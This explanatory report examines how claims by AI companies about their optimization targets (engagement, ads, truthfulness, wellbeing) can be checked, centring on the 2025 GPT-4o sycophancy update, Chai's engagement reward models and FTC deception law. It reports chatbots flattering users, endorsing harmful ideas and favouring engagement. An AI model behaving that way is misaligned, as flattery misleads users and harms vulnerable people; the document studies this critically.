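# How outsiders can check what AI companies say their products are optimized for

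## What AI companies say they optimize for, and what that can mean

An AI product's optimization target is whatever its company sets up training, product decisions or staff goals to increase, such as the accuracy of answers, the number of paying subscribers or the minutes people spend in the app. AI companies make public statements about their targets, often to deny having a particular one. They say, for example, that they do not build a chatbot to hold people's attention, or that advertisers cannot change its answers. Users cannot see the target, yet many take the product's advice on health, money or relationships, so regulators, courts, journalists, researchers and auditors have reason to ask whether the statements are true. Social media companies faced similar questions earlier. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with 48 US states for $18 billion over the effects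 of social media on teenagers' mental health, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026).

OpenAI has published two fairly specific statements. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, says that the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they found ChatGPT useful. OpenAI reasoned that users whom ChatGPT helps will want more from it and subscribe long term. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements, Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). One of them reads "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and another promises that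 ads do not influence the answers.

These two statements leave a lot unspecified. Engagement means how much and how often people use a product, and time spent is only one way to measure it. Someone who opens an app for two minutes every morning adds little time but counts every day toward daily active users, the number of different people who use a product on a given day. Meta reports that number to investors (an average of 3.64 billion across its apps in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga). OpenAI takes a return visit as a sign that the product worked. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, instead counted how often people return as engagement, alongside time spent, in its February 2026 post *Claude is a space to think*. It warned that neither necessarily goes with being helpful, since the most useful conversation may be a short one that doesn't lead to another.

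Both companies have a point, since people come back to slot machines as well as to good dictionaries. A return visit is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for something harder to measure, and we can't tell from the return rate alone which of the two a product resembles.

### What the companies have promised

Public statements about targets fall roughly into four kinds: claims about engagement, about commercial influence, about truthfulness or neutrality, and about users' wellbeing. OpenAI's pledge on time spent is the plainest engagement claim, and a news report on SpaceDaily read it as an apparent reference to Meta, TikTok and YouTube. (Simo had earlier overseen Meta's advertising business.)

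Companies make more claims about commercial influence, and these differ in what they rule out. Anthropic went furthest in the February post, ruling out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, advertiser influence on its responses, and product placements that users did not ask for. It kept the right to change course but said it would explain its reasons if it did. Google promised much less. In mid-January 2026 it said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Less than a week later, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026) that Google was preparing to run ads in its chatbot. These accounts can both be right if Google did not count those preparations as "current" plans. A statement about current plans also does not describe what a product is optimized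 for, and a company can change its plans later without having said anything false.

OpenAI promises that conversations in ChatGPT can influence the ads a user sees, but that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company picks an ad by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. The promise covers only the answers that ChatGPT gives, and a user may not notice where those stop. OpenAI's mock-up of a future format included a button for chatting directly with a holiday-cottage business. Willison (2026), in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, a blog entry that reuses OpenAI's title, remarked that the advertiser can presumably influence the answers in such a chat as much as it likes.

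Meta's clearest promise covers only Muse, a personal AI agent it launched in September 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or sending email, as well as answering questions. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), says that Muse does not share a person's conversations with Meta's ad systems. Other Meta products work under other terms, so it is wrong to quote this as a promise about "Meta's AI". Axios, in *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026), noted that the company's privacy policy lets it use data that people share with it to target ads. A critic had already complained to Fortune (2025) that Meta was mining people's conversations with chatbots.

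Companies make loftier claims about truthfulness and neutrality. In a 2023 television interview, Elon Musk announced the venture that became xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, and promised a "maximum truth-seeking" AI. OpenAI described ChatGPT's answers as independent and unbiased. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have, the company wrote that it wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest. Anthropic has also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An automatic classifier flagged it in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May. These figures come from the company's own classifier, but most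 truthfulness claims come with less evidence. They show a model falling short of its maker's stated aim in conversations where flattery might do harm.

Wellbeing claims are the hardest to check. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it builds ChatGPT to help people thrive, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also offered a test: if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured? That question may be useful for discussion within the company, but an auditor can't use it. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, made a more measurable claim. In October 2025, as it prepared to end such chats for under-18s, it said in a statement to Fortune (2025) that it would limit their chat time to two hours a day at first and then lower the limit until November 25. An outsider can check that limit with a stopwatch, but would learn little from it about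 what the company was trying to increase while the teenagers were chatting, because the limit only governs access.

The new personal agents are harder to sort this way. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and described them in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. On December 2 it opened them to more subscribers and promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they find ways to help before the user asks, such as noticing a higher internet bill and looking for a better deal. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, drafts emails and manages calendars (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that a personal agent will work around the clock on its owner's behalf and free up time.

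An agent that works while its owner is away can be very successful while taking up almost none of the owner's time. A pledge about time spent then barely constrains the company, and whose interests guide the spending matters more. By Meta's own account, shopping is already the main use of Muse (headline of Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case*). OpenAI has given some users Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases too, on the principle that the user, not an advertiser, should initiate them. That principle is easy to apply when someone asks for running shoes, but it is less clear who initiated the purchase when an agent suggests the shoes unprompted and the user taps "approve".

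### How a company makes and updates a chatbot

To see what "optimize" could refer to in all this, it helps to follow a chatbot from training to release.

A chatbot begins as a model that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. At that point it has absorbed a lot about language and the world, and has little tendency to answer a question helpfully. Post-training comes next. In this stage the company trains the model to respond in preferred ways, commonly by the following steps:

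1. People write or select good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a grader picks the better one. The grader may be a person, or another model that follows written guidelines.
3. From many such picks the company trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers graders prefer.
4. The chatbot answers a great many more questions. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

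The score is the reward signal. It can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. A company can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give.

The usual formula for step 3 turns the reward model's scores for two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the predicted chance that a grader prefers A: 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean 50%, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the graders' actual picks as well as possible. The formula has no term for accuracy or the user's long-term interest. If graders lean towards the friendlier of two answers, the friendlier answer gets the higher score.

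Post-training usually produces several candidate versions. Companies often choose among them with an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The team has a goal metric, which it is trying to raise, and guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen beyond a set limit. The launch decision is the choice to release one candidate to everyone.

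Companies with large products can detect very small differences this way. In an invented example, a million people get the old version and a million get the new one, and 40.0% of the first group and 40.4% of the second come back the next day. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so a gap of 0.4 is almost certainly real. No single user would notice any difference. If a team made twenty such launches and the gains added up, the return rate would rise by eight percentage points.

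OpenAI has described one decision of this general kind. In March 2026 it reported that its advertising pilot in the United States had no impact on "consumer trust metrics", that few users dismissed the ads, and that the ads were becoming more relevant. Based on these results, it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it added plans for five more countries. Trust seems to have served as a guardrail, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what the trust metrics measure, how large a drop it would have accepted, or which goal metric the pilot was meant to raise.

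### Four places where a target can sit

The reward signal is the first place to look, and it is probably what most people imagine when a company says what it optimizes a model for. Companies can change this signal. For example, after an update in early 2025 made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. Written aims can also shape the reward signal. Anthropic calls Claude's constitution a crucial part of its training process, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it.

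A company can train a model for one target and use another to decide which model to launch. In the invented test, suppose that the reward signal came only from graders who judged helpfulness and never saw any usage data. Post-training produced two candidates, one that stops when it has answered the question and one that also offers to continue tomorrow. The graders rated them equally, but the second raises next-day returns by 0.4 points, so the team launches it. The company can truthfully say that it does not train its model to increase engagement, but it would be false to say that it does not optimize for engagement, because it chose this model for its effect on engagement.

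Staff goals and pay can also influence what a product is optimized for. A team whose bonus depends on weekly users will propose different features to test than a team whose bonus depends on correct answers, even if both use the same reward signal and launch rules. It will also argue differently when a guardrail metric drops. OpenAI's two statements and Anthropic's post contain nothing about how either company sets such goals.

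The source of revenue is furthest from the model, and companies disagree about how much it matters. Anthropic argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company introduces them, as they become part of revenue targets and product development. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its advertising plan, has voiced a similar worry. OpenAI has replied, in effect, that it wrote its principles before it built the ad platform, puts user trust ahead of revenue, and also earns money from subscriptions and business customers.

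The economics give some support to the critics. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra hour of conversation uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue. With advertising, a longer conversation can bring in more money because it has room for more ads. A pledge not to optimize for time spent therefore costs a subscription company little, but costs a company that sells ads some revenue, which is perhaps why OpenAI made it when it did. Subscription companies still have a reason to encourage return visits, because subscribers who stop coming back will eventually cancel. Anthropic's objection to rewarding return visits therefore applies to its own business too, though more weakly.

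A statement about a product can reveal little about how the company plans to make money from it, as with Meta's Muse. Muse has no advertising, but Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company is exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in money, according to Axios in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more revenue per user than Meta's apps, as Bell reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). These plans are consistent with the statement about advertising, and subscriptions of $20 and $100 a month may supply part of the money. But if Meta came to earn a commission on what Muse buys, it could have a commercial reason to make Muse favour one shop over another, even without ads. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay on personal agents doesn't clarify this. The trade publication PPC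 Land found that the essay, which runs to roughly 6,500 words, never mentions advertising.

### Why using the chatbot, or asking it, does not settle the matter

Outsiders can check some statements by using the product. One unlabelled ad, for example, would refute OpenAI's promise to always label ads. But using the product isn't enough to confirm what it is optimized for, because the same behaviour can come from several targets, or from none that anybody chose.

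For *No license required* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America tested companion chatbots and found that they consistently flattered and agreed with the test user, sometimes endorsing harmful ideas. The group pointed out that this can boost engagement, which gives developers a motive. The behaviour is worth reporting and the motive is plausible, but a company would get the same flattery if its graders simply liked agreeable answers and nobody had ever looked at usage. Anthropic's figures on sycophancy raise a similar problem, since they show flattery in a model that the company says it trains for honesty. Anthropic admits that its understanding of how models translate goals into specific behaviours "is still developing". If the people who hold the training records cannot reliably predict behaviour from a target, an outsider who can only chat with the model will not reliably infer the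 target from its behaviour.

A user also sees only one version of the product, so they can't see the effect of an A/B test, which is a difference between two large groups. Commercial steering is just as hard for a single user to spot. When an assistant recommends a mattress to someone who sleeps badly, the recommendation looks the same whether or not there is a commercial motive behind it.

Researchers can do somewhat better by combining methods. *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025) compared the responsible-AI principles behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with the companies' technical documentation and with direct evaluations of the chatbots, and found significant gaps between rhetoric and practice. This is evidence that public principles are a poor guide to products, but it doesn't show which measurement decided whether a product launched.

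Asking a chatbot what it is optimized for provides weaker evidence than observing its behavior. A model cannot look up the experiment that compared it with other candidates, or the bonus plan of the team that released it, unless the company provides those documents. Its answer comes from the text it learned from, its post-training, and any instructions the company places before the conversation. That text may well include the company's own announcements, and the company could train the model to repeat them, so a denial that it was built to keep users hooked would read the same whether or not it was true. An admission would be hardly better evidence, because the training text also includes many people's claims that chatbots are built to do this.

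## How user approval became a training target: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company's staff and internal documents can reveal things about its targets that its chatbot cannot. The fullest public record of this kind concerns an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI then explained in some detail how it trains and chooses its models, and over the next seven months employees told reporters several things it had left out.

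### The new reward signal

OpenAI published its main account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company trains each update on a mix of reward signals. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

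Besides training on user ratings, OpenAI made other changes in the update, involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Some invented numbers show how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. If one new signal gets a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer still wins, by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If both get a fifth, the flattering answer wins, because 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04. Someone who tested each signal separately would have seen no problem. (The real update mixed changes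 of different kinds, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI pointed out, so the ratings contain useful information. But they record what someone thought of an answer at the time. A person who asks whether a business plan is sound may well give a thumbs-up to a yes, even if the business fails months later. OpenAI had conceded something like this a few days earlier in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction also has to be measured, and if the company used return visits to measure it, its fix for flattery would reward the model for engagement.

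### Why the update passed review

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the launch for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

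OpenAI doesn't mention the return visits in its own account. The company wrote that its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and that it launched the model because the people who tried it had responded well. Return visits could easily fall under usage patterns, so the accounts are compatible. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would think the company picked the version people liked, and wouldn't learn that this version also brought them back more often.

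Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. The tracking was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

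HH then went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, or in A/B testing terms, no guardrail metric for it, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The team had only its impression of HH as evidence against it, while the test results were good, and OpenAI launched HH. The company has since said that this was the wrong decision.

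OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some of them worried more about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both statements can be true if nobody brought that discussion into the formal review. Slack messages have dates and authors, so an investigator who obtained them could probably establish quickly how clear the warning was.

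### The rollback to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI toned the model down by changing the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. That diagnosis is firmer than the one OpenAI published.

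OpenAI described the restored version, a late-March update called GG, as giving "more balanced responses". Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI went back to GG because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GG was presumably more balanced than HH, but OpenAI's description gave users little hint that the company thought GG was too flattering as well.

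The Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for many of these cases because it was available for less than a week. GG had been the default for weeks before that and became the default again afterward. We also can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have stayed well with a less agreeable chatbot.

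### Training on users' choices between two answers

OpenAI also used user signals other than thumbs ratings. The Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that OpenAI had shifted towards one-click feedback from users and away from professionals' evaluations of answers, and that this had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A blog entry of the same title by ziyunli quotes the story's description of the method. ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into training data. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

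With LUPO, users themselves made the choices. Unlike a hired grader, a user who asks about their own marriage has a personal stake in whether the answer is pleasant to read.

People involved in the training told the Journal that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But these versions produced a large increase in daily active users on internal dashboards, which one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

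We'd expect this if users' choices rewarded likeability far more than ability. We'd also expect it if the model had become better company in ways that a science test can't detect, which many users would count as an improvement. The only evidence for the size of the bump is an adjective used by one unnamed person. The reporting also concerns GPT-4o in general, so it is unclear how much LUPO contributed to HH. Still, OpenAI's post-mortem mentions side-by-side preferences only as something its A/B tests measure. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI left out of its public explanation of the April failure a user signal that it collected on an enormous scale.

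### User targets after the rollback

OpenAI first responded by changing its review process. In the May post, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to expert spot checks, and block launches over personality or reliability problems even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using user feedback, which it considered critical, and it held its own staff responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong later gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same reason for tracking return visits that appears in the August 2025 statement.

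GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

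This is unusually direct evidence of a staff goal, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's pledge about time spent. The reported goal could be met either by attracting new users or by getting existing users to come more often. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 700 million people each use ChatGPT three days a week, which makes 300 million users on an average day. To reach 315 million, the company could add 35 million people with the same habits, perhaps by launching in new countries, or it could change existing users' habits so that they come an average of 3.15 days a week.

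Altman escalated to a "code red" on December 1, in a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and a delay to other work, including agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Bloomberg reported that Altman didn't say exactly which fixes should come first, while the AP, relaying the Journal, listed speed, reliability and personalization. Schechner and colleagues reported the most relevant instruction here, which was to boost ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

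Seven months after OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for the GPT-4o failure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking for greater use of that feedback. According to the Journal, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. He may be right. OpenAI had promised better checks on what user feedback does to a model, but outsiders can't see whether those checks have since stopped a launch.

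OpenAI said that it took account of users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as Fortune (2026) reported in February, and users can now adjust the warmth themselves. In May 2026 the company updated its default model and announced that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The new version also asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. In this case OpenAI used user feedback to measure accuracy, and asking fewer follow-up questions would, if anything, shorten conversations. A company's use of user feedback therefore doesn't by itself prove that it is trying to increase engagement.

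OpenAI also aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Hess (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry heats up* that internal data put ChatGPT close to that number in late July 2026. Days later the company announced more than a billion "active users", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December it claimed over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

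In the July announcement, quoted in Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*, OpenAI also reported that users send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. This figure measures engagement, though OpenAI presented it as growing confidence in the technology. Its meaning depends on whether the average includes people who stopped using ChatGPT within those six months.

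Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company engineered ChatGPT to agree with users in order to prolong conversations, collect more data and sell more subscriptions, the Miami Herald reported. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that an overly agreeable design encourages people to spend more time with the chatbot, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, but we can't tell from these features what the company was trying to increase.

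The published evidence doesn't fully support Florida's claim. OpenAI rewarded approval, chose a version that people returned to more often, and overrode a warning that this version flattered them. But neither the company nor the reporters' sources describe anyone asking for flattery to lengthen conversations. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, though this is less reassuring because it went back to GG. State attorneys general may already have better evidence. In June 2026 they subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Bernama (2026), citing the Journal, reported that the coalition included 42 states and added "model sycophancy" to the list of subjects.

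### Chai, which optimized for engagement openly

Two years before HH, a company called Chai Research published a description of how it kept people chatting. Users of its app talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wrote that engagement and entertainment were the critical property to optimize. Their chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model that is tiny by present standards, so the results are history. The method is easy to follow, though:

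1. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. Under one scheme a reply was good if the user carried on talking, and under another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. A third scheme required both.
2. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply was good, given the conversation so far.
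3. When a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, typically four, and the app sent the one with the highest estimate.

Chai then ran a 30-day A/B test with new users, comparing the three schemes with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What counted as a good reply | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carried on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
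| The user didn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 30.3% would raise a return rate of 10% to about 13%. In other tests, the company reported conversations up to 70% longer. The paper reads like a draft and has an "X" where some results should be, so there is little reason to trust the decimals. But the differences in retention are larger than the stated margins of about 4.5%.

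The scheme that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention. A company could therefore truthfully promise not to optimize for conversation length, adopt the second scheme, and get twice the gain in returning users it would have gotten from the first.

Approval and engagement also do not always rise together. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the top rating barely distinguished good replies from ordinary ones. With GPT-4o, however, the employees said that approval and return visits both rose.

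Chai used the reward model only to choose among the chatbot's finished drafts and didn't retrain the chatbot on these scores, so a denial about training wouldn't cover this arrangement either.

Chai's follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), defined engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. The paper's formula divides the share of a test group active around a given moment by the same share in the control group. Anyone who has left the app counts as zero, so the result reflects return visits as well as time spent, which someone reading only the written definition could easily miss.

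### Who revealed what about GPT-4o

Most of what is known about OpenAI's usage goals comes from employees whom the reporters did not name.

| Fact | Who revealed it | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings became a reward signal and probably amplified sycophancy | OpenAI | Its own early assessment |
| There was no launch test for sycophancy, and good A/B results decided the launch | OpenAI | Its own account |
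| Users were more likely to return daily to HH | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Four employees |
| GG was sycophantic too | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Their reporting and Altman's post on X |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers (LUPO) | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by ziyunli | People involved in the training |
| Staff had a goal of 5% more daily active users | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | An internal memo |
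| Altman asked for "better use of user signals" | Schechner and colleagues | An internal memo |
| OpenAI aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 | The Wall Street Journal, relayed by Bloomberg Law | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The weight of each reward signal, and what the "primary" one measured | No public source | |
| How much HH raised the return rate, and how much that counted in the decision | No public source | |
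| Whether staff pay or bonuses depended on the user goals | No public source | |
| Which later models OpenAI trained on users' choices, and whether a sycophancy test has ever blocked a launch | No public source | |

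## Turning a company's statement into a claim that evidence can refute

Even if an investigator obtained every document missing from the public record on GPT-4o, people could read the same launch memo and disagree about whether it refutes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". It is better to settle what the sentence means before looking at the evidence, because afterwards each side will prefer the meaning that suits it.

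### Six steps, worked through on one sentence

1. Quote the exact words, along with the sentences around them.
2. Fix the product, the users and the dates.
3. Name the level meant: the reward signal, launch decisions, staff goals or the source of revenue.
4. Define the metric precisely enough that two people with the same data would get the same number.
5. List what would contradict the claim, and what would not.
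6. Say who holds that evidence.

In its guidance on food advertising, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, also starts by identifying the representations that an advertisement makes. OpenAI published its sentence on January 16, 2026, next to its promise to put user trust ahead of revenue.

Paraphrasing such a claim can change its meaning a great deal. For example, "OpenAI does not measure time spent" would be false. In October 2026 the company reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). But a company can measure something without trying to raise it, and OpenAI presumably needs to know how long sessions last to show its break reminders.

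OpenAI's post announced an advertising test for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, an $8 monthly plan. The sentence isn't limited to those users, so it is natural to apply it to everyone who uses ChatGPT. It is also in the present tense, so OpenAI's selection of version HH nine months earlier can't contradict it, though that selection does show how OpenAI has made such choices.

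The sentence doesn't specify a level either. "We do not optimize" most naturally covers the reward signal, launch decisions and staff goals together. A revenue incentive to lengthen conversations is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't contradict the claim, because a company can have the incentive and not act on it.

A claim about "time spent" needs a denominator. Suppose 40 of 100 accounts open ChatGPT on a given day and use it for ten minutes each. With a new version, 50 accounts open it, for nine minutes each. Time per active user has fallen by 10%, but time per account has risen from 4 minutes to 4.5, or 12.5%. Time per account is the better measure here because it also reflects how many people the new version brought back. Investigators should also exclude time an agent spends working while its user is away.

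After these steps, the claim might read, "Since January 16, 2026, no reward signal, launch rule or staff goal for ChatGPT has given credit for more minutes of use per account." This version can be compared with documents, unlike the original sentence.

| Level | Would contradict the claim | Would not contradict it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Training scores that are higher when users stay longer | Longer answers that graders preferred for their content | Post-training staff, in training settings and logs |
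| Launch decisions | Time spent as a goal metric, or a rule against versions that reduce it | A chart of time spent that had no effect on the choice | Product and data staff, in experiment records |
| Staff goals | A team target or bonus for longer use | A forecast of minutes, used only to order computing power | Managers and finance staff, in planning and pay records |

A rule against launching versions that reduce time spent is easy to overlook, because the company would call it a guardrail. Over many launches, the rule blocks decreases and allows increases, so time spent drifts upward. A limit on increases would have the opposite effect and be good evidence for OpenAI's claim.

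### Ways to keep a statement true

A company can limit what its statement rules out by naming a narrow metric, as OpenAI did when it named time spent but not return visits, or by adding a qualifier. For example, "We do not optimize solely for time spent" would be true of a company that gave time spent half the weight in every launch decision. OpenAI's sentence has no such qualifier, which makes it easier to test than many corporate promises.

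A company can also rename a goal as a forecast, much as Mark Zuckerberg has distinguished goals from milestones. The best check is how the company responded when it missed the forecast. If managers started new projects or cut bonuses, they were treating it as a goal.

A company's statement may be true of only one team, such as the researchers who train the model but don't decide what to launch. An investigator can write a broader claim that covers every team and any measure of how long or how often people use the product, then ask the company to confirm it. A refusal is weak evidence, because lawyers advise against signing statements that others wrote, but it may show which part of the claim the company is unsure of.

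### What US consumer law adds

The law doesn't let a company rely on a statement's literal meaning alone. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The agency doesn't have to show that the statement actually deceived anyone. It considers the overall impression, and accurate details further down may not correct a false headline. If reasonable consumers could take a statement in several ways and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for that meaning.

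This matters most for the narrow metric. Some reasonable readers may take OpenAI's sentence to mean that it isn't trying to get them to use ChatGPT more. If teams were working to make existing users come back more often, that meaning would be false even if nobody had looked at minutes of use. OpenAI could reply that it said in August 2025 that it was interested in return visits, but the January post doesn't mention them, and many of its readers will not have seen the earlier post.

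The FTC doesn't hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Someone who expected ChatGPT to hurry them out of every conversation would be making a similar mistake. The agency also generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and a promise to help people "thrive" may well count as that. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk with a specific promise than with a vague one, which is bad for outsiders who want promises they can check.

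Materiality should be easier to establish, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The FTC is slower to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge for themselves, since sellers who want repeat business have little to gain from lying about them. But users can't judge what an AI product is optimized for, however often they use it.

A company can also break the law by making a claim without adequate support. The FTC's policy on advertising substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before publishing them. How much support they need depends on factors such as the harm the claim would do if it were false and the cost of checking it. Evidence gathered later does not remove the violation, though the FTC may decide not to sue if that evidence shows the claim was true.

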